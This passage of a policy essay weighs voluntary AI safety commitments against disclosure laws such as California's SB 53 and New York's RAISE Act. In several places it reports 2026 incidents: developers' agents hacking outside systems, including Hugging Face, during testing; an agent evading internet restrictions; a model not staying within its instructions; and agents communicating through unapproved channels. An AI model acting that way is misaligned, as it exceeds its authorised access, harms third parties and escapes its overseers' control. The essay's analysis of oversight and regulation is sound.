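- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages they could face over joint research or standards, if they notify the government first.
- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan.
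- They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence and give those who follow it a defence against antitrust claims.

Sacks's post is inconsistent on this point. He tells the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it, but he also accuses them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel. Each company can slow down alone without legal risk, but the joint slowdown that would solve the dilemma is legally risky unless the government takes part. That gives the companies an honest reason to involve the government, though it doesn't follow that they need the particular rules they have asked for.

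### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so the companies presented them as a temporary step before regulation rather than a substitute for it.

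In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

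OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that category as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section, and the lower figure fits the individual scores better.

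A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The study therefore can't measure compliance itself and may understate what companies did.

The scoring was generous in other respects. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnered with a child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

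The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies were much more willing to document the promises that helped sell their products, as the argument from competition predicts. However, secrecy about security would also produce part of this pattern.

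The study gives stronger support to the premise about verification. Almost 18 months after the first companies signed, a team that reviewed hundreds of documents often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues say this is because nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments and much of the wording was vague. They recommend precise promises, suited to each company's business, that the public can check. A voluntary scheme could adopt all of these changes.

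A company that can't see what its AI agents are doing can break a commitment without meaning to, and outsiders who rely on its reports will be no better informed. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face until four days after the platform disclosed the breach, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Promises that companies withdrew

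The best-documented withdrawal of a voluntary commitment is Anthropic's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable and pledged to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with a new version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

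The new condition matches the game closely. Anthropic will accept delays for the sake of safety when it is far enough ahead, but not when a rival could overtake it. That may be a reasonable policy for one company, since a pause that only lets a less careful developer take the lead could make everyone less safe. But it also means the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest.

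The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Several leaders have said they would support a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals do not specify what would trigger such a pause or who would end it.

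The index also grades nine companies in six subjects, including the quality of their safety frameworks. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
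| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of AI regulation, so a more sceptical panel might have graded less harshly. The grades also reflect judgments about what a company ought to do, as well as whether it kept its word. The specific findings are easier to check. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety, and xAI has no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

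The company with the best grade also drew the most attention for withdrawing a pledge, so it is hard to blame the problem on a few careless firms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

Companies have also backed away from voluntary commitments other than pauses. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic has kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People disagree about whether working with the military is wrong, but the reversals show that a company can drop a public ban once a large customer wants it lifted.

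Being free to change a promise has advantages too. A company that wrote its policy in 2023 had to guess what models would be like in 2026, and holding it to a mistaken safeguard would help nobody. Governments also reverse their policies. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, while the voluntary commitments from the same period formally remained in place. A statute is harder to undo than either because repeal takes a public vote. Under disclosure laws, a developer can still revise its policy but must follow whichever version it has published.

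### Who decides how much risk to take

In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always supported regulation.

Customers and shareholders have some influence over a developer because customers can go elsewhere and shareholders can sell their shares. People who are neither lack that influence, but an accident could still harm them. A company may therefore reject a safeguard that they would want.

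A libertarian can reply that elections give people only a slight say in what an agency does, and give none to the foreigners whom an American model might harm. Tabarrok's argument that politicians neglect harm beyond their borders applies here too. Even so, a legislature must vote in public and answer to some of the people at risk, while a company can change its safety policy without the consent of any of them. This difference supports a role for public institutions in setting the limits, but it doesn't establish how strict the limits should be.

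### Work that developers did stop

Events in 2026 also gave evidence that developers will slow down voluntarily. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

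In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

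These decisions count against the strongest form of the race argument, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. OpenAI gave up a planned release even though at least one close rival was ready to take its customers. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

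The pauses are weaker evidence that promises will prevent a first accident, because each followed one or more incidents. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the work continued despite the warnings and stopped only after the public incidents. A company can learn from a small incident, but waiting for one won't help if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

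The pauses were also fairly short, since two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume. By early December, OpenAI's latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter by the commentator thezvi. The release doesn't show that OpenAI resumed too soon, since the company may have fixed the problem, but outsiders had little independent evidence either way.

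Sacks would say that the pauses prove his point, since lawsuits and wary customers gave OpenAI every reason to act. Sincere concern about safety would explain them equally well. Both companies also faced an unusually hostile public and possible new laws, so the pauses are weak evidence of what they would do without the threat of regulation.

Developers have since offered more. The same newsletter reports that OpenAI has allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its basic models predict text, which it suggests could help people track and pace progress. Amodei followed his September essay with a second part, which describes five things AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could considerably weaken the objection about verification if they can choose what to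 examine and publish what they find.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt codes for preventing pollution and accidents. The programme originally had no outside inspectors and, in practice, no penalties.

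*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies, adjusting for the size and type of their plants. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and if anything more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary scheme without explicit penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

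That is a fair warning about AI, but the programme may have done better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that participation cut accidents at members' plants by more than half. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, AI developers' promises should be more reliable where a failure would hurt the developer itself than where it would mainly hurt strangers.

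Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), so titled because a serious accident at any plant could have closed them all. INPO sent teams of experienced engineers, some borrowed from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It then presented the grades to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

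INPO's criticism was also much harder to ignore because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine an operator or shut its reactor. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing report on its management, and senior executives left. Rees's history suggests that private oversight can find problems early and apply pressure that officials can't, but that it works much better when a regulator can shut the plant down.

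The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because American utilities of the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a less careful competitor, so its managers weren't in the race shown in the table. Utilities could also share safety information freely, and engineers already understood the main hazards of the technology. AI developers compete for the same customers, and as of December 2026 no American regulator has clear statutory power to stop a frontier model on safety grounds.

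AI developers resemble nuclear operators in one way, because one company's disaster could bring harsh rules for all of them. They have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members were the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Unlike Responsible Care, the Forum seems to have attracted the better performers. That doesn't show that membership improved them, since large frontier developers publish more about safety anyway.

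### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some reports use only the first part of this title and others only the second, but they refer to the same document. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, for example, uses only the second part and describes the same signatories and terms.

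The signatories represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Both newspapers list Greg Brockman as signing for OpenAI, while the Associated Press names Altman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Every signatory company except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments.

Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of control:

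1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
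4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

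The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments, and an outside auditor could help address the lack of verification. But the auditor checks whether controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could still pass. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. No layer commits a company to slow down or stop at any particular level of risk.

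Nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". In the two-developer game, an auditor who catches every developer that moves fast still changes nothing if the penalty is zero. Embarrassment and lost customers could act as a penalty, but only if people outside the company learn the audit's result. The agreement therefore has inspections like INPO's, but it lacks the kind of regulator that gave INPO's inspections force.

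A company that claims to follow the accord but secretly doesn't might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and a company that sells shares can't lawfully mislead investors about something important to them. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it would be hard for the company to argue that its safety practices don't matter to investors. But these laws punish deception, so they don't apply to a developer that openly abandons its commitment.

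The Cato Institute gave the accord qualified approval. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes a path towards a self-regulation standard and calls the framework a positive step in many ways, but cautions that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The approval fits the libertarian case, since the accord gives officials no new power over models. However, the accord also leaves their existing powers intact. All four of its layers bind the companies, and none would have prevented the order against Fable 5.

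The accord soon became less clearly voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which the companies had already promised to do voluntarily. After the events of June, a developer may not feel free to refuse. The deadline makes companies more likely to hire auditors, but it relies on the kind of informal pressure that libertarians object to, and a later administration could drop it without a vote in Congress.

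## Disclosure laws as a first step

California enacted SB 53 exactly a year before the executives signed the unenforceable White House accord. The law lets the state sue a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. Many of the law's supporters present it as a first step.

Supporters of starting with a disclosure law make four claims. It costs little, because the developers it covers already publish most of what it requires. It turns their promises into legal duties. It gives legislators evidence for deciding on later rules, and it is easy to amend in light of that evidence. In the two-period example, disclosure did better than either inaction or a strict rule, but the example assumed rather than showed that disclosure would be cheap and informative. California's first year allows a partial check of these claims.

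### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required much more. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a safety plan, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance. *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts SB 1047's maximum fine at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training and 30% for repeat offences, or $10 million and $30 million if the computing cost $100 million.

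The opponents in 2024 included OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democrats in Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein objected that the duties were vague and that state governments lacked the resources to enforce such a technical law.

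Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it wasn't based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

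Two of those objections apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It too covers only the largest models and applies regardless of how people use them. The main change was in how much the state would require of developers.

In between, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report warned of "irreversible harms", as Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025) noted. It advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices, that outsiders verify their claims, and that reporting incidents be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. As a historical warning, it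 cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reporting but not verification. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits from 2030, but by September legislators had dropped them to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed the attorney general's power to update the definitions, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which may explain why summaries of the law give different figures for it. Anthropic supported the final bill, but two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. The Senate accepted it by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA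 SB53* (2025).

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on large developers, the ones with more than $500 million in revenue. AGORA's copy of the statute sets these deadlines:

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | At or before release |
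| Send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators and makes sure its staff follow the framework. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

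Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees without such duties have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee who made the report each month on the investigation.

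Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A laboratory above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report incidents, though the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it to be much closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

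| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | $100 million spent on computing | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
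| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

When Hochul signed the act, she also announced an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and publish a yearly report. A company covered by both laws will in practice have to meet New York's shorter deadline.

### Companies, models or uses

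SB 53 regulates how a company behaves, but whether it applies depends partly on the models the company trains. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage on the company instead, and its sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

They think that counting training operations is already a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but could outperform many frontier models at coding. Such models also improve when they get more computing time to answer, which a count of training operations misses. The count is also ambiguous, because legislators would have to decide whether it includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run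 that the developer restarted.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the count. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* claims that no existing model met the threshold when Newsom signed the law, but the research institute Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 used several times the threshold number of operations.

If a law instead applied to any model that shows a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for one. Some dangers also don't come from a single model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the monitoring system. Many small models working together might do what none could do alone. OpenAI has since said that capable agents can now "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

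Jeremy Howard wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can't detect or repair a fault that arose in training, and that regulating uses burdens far more people. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI systems involved in important decisions. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

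They compare frontier developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A model that a company runs on its own computers and keeps modifying is more like the financial product.

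This approach would also avoid the need to define what counts as a new model. A company could report what it had discovered at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to raise its systems' capabilities substantially. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

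A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under a threshold, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue. Small companies are a harder problem, because a rule for the biggest spenders won't be enough if models well behind the frontier can one day help someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, and the two doubt the controls would work without close international cooperation.

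Entity-based regulation can be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, and don't choose among them. A libertarian might also worry that officials who supervise a whole company have more opportunities to interfere with it than officials who can ask about only one model.

### Cost, paperwork and trade secrets

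The claim that disclosure is cheap is fairly convincing for companies that already publish similar information. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight of them. A developer can include its transparency report in the technical document it would release with a model anyway. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and others already followed.

Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that OpenAI and Meta described the signed law as constructive or encouraging. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz praised the provisions for start-ups but objected that the law regulates how companies develop AI and could entrench the largest companies.

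Some of the compliance work is new. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* singles out the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed. Lawyers also have to settle when a company "discovers" an incident, since the statute doesn't define the word and the deadline depends on it. These tasks might occupy a small team, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. Compliance costs more for a developer that had published little, but the public also learns more about that developer.

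The R Street Institute column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Its author says ChatGPT largely wrote that passage, and endorses it. The right to redact such information addresses most of the objection, though every redaction also leaves the public knowing less.

The trade-secret complaint is stronger against another California law, which, unlike SB 53, makes developers describe their training data. xAI sued to block the training-data law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

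### Enforcing a company's own promises

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Its published framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a narrower reading in the safety report released with the model.

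The published framework gave an outside group a specific promise to check, as supporters of disclosure had hoped. But OpenAI had written the promise and offered its own interpretation of it when it released the model. If ambiguous wording protects a company in court, its lawyers have a reason to write the next framework more vaguely. They could replace "We will install these safeguards before release" with "We will consider appropriate safeguards," which the company could hardly break.

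Companies can also limit what the state can enforce by choosing which commitments to put in the document the law covers. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it dropped that policy's pledge to pause, and SB 53 didn't prevent this. Developers can change even the promises in their legal frameworks, though they must publish the change within 30 days.

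The fines are also small. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of sales. Suppose skipping a promised safeguard would save a developer $10 million, and the state would detect the violation 30% of the time. The expected fine would be $300,000, leaving the developer $9.7 million better off on average, unless a court counts many violations or bad publicity drives away customers.

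California's largest case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

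If Bonta wins, a libertarian can cite the case as evidence that existing law was enough. But the case also suggests how disclosure might strengthen existing law. Bonta supports his argument that the attack was foreseeable by noting that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A detailed risk report could likewise help a prosecutor show that a harm was foreseeable. Developers will notice this, however, and may write less candid reports.

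### Incidents that developers needn't report

Legislators need to hear about dangerous incidents before anyone dies, but the incident reporting rules are the weakest part of SB 53. A developer has to report a loss of control, or the theft of a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

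The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the year, unless the conduct of OpenAI's agents met the law's test for deception. The July 2025 draft of the bill would probably have required a report, because it covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property".

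The narrow definition spares developers from reporting trivial faults, but it excludes most near misses. Suppose a weakness lets AI agents escape harmlessly twenty times for every escape that injures somebody. If developers report only injuries, the state will miss an average of twenty warnings before it receives its first report. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

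The public will learn even less than the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, in early 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but outsiders can't readily tell how many of them, if any, developers reported under SB 53.

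Officials may share individual reports with the legislature or the federal government before the summary appears, so the evidence can inform later rules even though the reports are confidential. But confidentiality makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether those rules are justified. Anonymity is also difficult with only five to eight companies. A summary detailed enough to be useful might identify the developer, and removing the identifying details might leave readers with little to learn from it.

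The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, calls SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047 because it bases rules on demonstrated risks and leaves room for experiment. Its approval depends on the state analysing the information developers disclose. If developers file routine forms that nobody uses, the foundation thinks SB 53 could show the limits of transparency laws.

### Easy to amend, easy to tighten

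A static threshold needs regular amendment. The Reason Foundation notes that the efficiency of AI algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, in 32 months a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with a quarter of the computing power and fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

State legislators can probably amend disclosure laws fast enough to keep up with AI. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and California passes hundreds of bills a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours stronger AI rules, points out that Congress is much slower, and would want any federal version to let an agency update the thresholds and reporting duties.

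Critics fear this flexibility because legislators who can easily amend a law can easily tighten it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, is the state's counterpart to NEPA, the federal law on environmental studies. Lawsuits under CEQA have held up a great deal of housing. Legislators weren't solely responsible, because California's Supreme Court extended the act in 1972 to private projects that need a public permit.

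SB 53 lacks the two features that make CEQA so obstructive. A developer doesn't need the state to accept its report before releasing a model, and private opponents can't sue under the disclosure rules. A critic could reasonably support SB 53 as long as neither feature is added.

So far, some bills have become weaker and others stricter. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and New York's amendments weakened the RAISE Act. Illinois then went further by requiring audits. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit rules could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

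The critics are probably right that disclosure makes stricter rules more likely. Legislators will have a reason to act if the reports reveal serious dangers, and the Reason Foundation expects pressure for "heavier tools" even if the reports are empty. Only credible evidence of low risk would help the libertarian side, and a law that collects so few incidents is badly suited to providing it. People who want regulation to stay light therefore have a reason to want better reporting.

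### Waiting for Congress

Kevin Frazier opposed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and wanted a uniform federal law instead. He thought its terms were vague, that New York's attorney general lacked the resources to enforce it well, that there might not be enough auditors, and that its fines could be too low for large companies and too high for small ones.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) replied that such objections apply to almost any law. Every statute contains some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and a fixed fine always hurts a small company more. He argued that critics should reject a decent bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to pass it. He also argued that a first state law can't create a patchwork, because it has nothing to conflict with, and that later states might simply copy it. If they didn't,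 Congress could still override the state laws.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much Frazier's position depends on Congress. Suppose a state law is worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. A better federal law would be worth 15 a year and has a 30% chance of arriving after two years. Waiting for it is worth 0.3 × 15 × 8, or 36. Passing the state law now is worth 100, or 112 if Congress is still as likely to replace it with the better law. Waiting would be the better choice only if the federal law were more than 83% likely and passing the state law ruled it out. The calculation doesn't support Salib's position if the state law does more harm than good, because its value would then be negative.

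Events have mostly supported him. He doubted that Congress would act soon, and 18 months later it still hasn't passed a frontier AI law. New York did largely copy California. But the bill he urged readers to accept also required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks, and the amended version no longer bans the release of a model that poses such a risk. With Illinois's audit rule, the states' requirements for developers have also begun to differ, so the case for a single national law is stronger than it was in 2025.

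### Disclosure without a duty to act

ARI objects that SB 53 does too little. Nobody systematically checks whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a developer discovers a serious danger in a model already on sale, the law doesn't require it to reduce that danger. ARI quotes the working group's view that "transparency alone is insufficient" and Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

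A company that discloses a risk and then ignores it will find it harder to defend a negligence claim, which gives developers some reason to act. But this incentive comes from liability, so it weakens where the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* is more dismissive, arguing that this kind of disclosure would not have prevented Chernobyl and that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash. Those failures don't show that disclosure does nothing, since nobody knows how many smaller failures it prevented.

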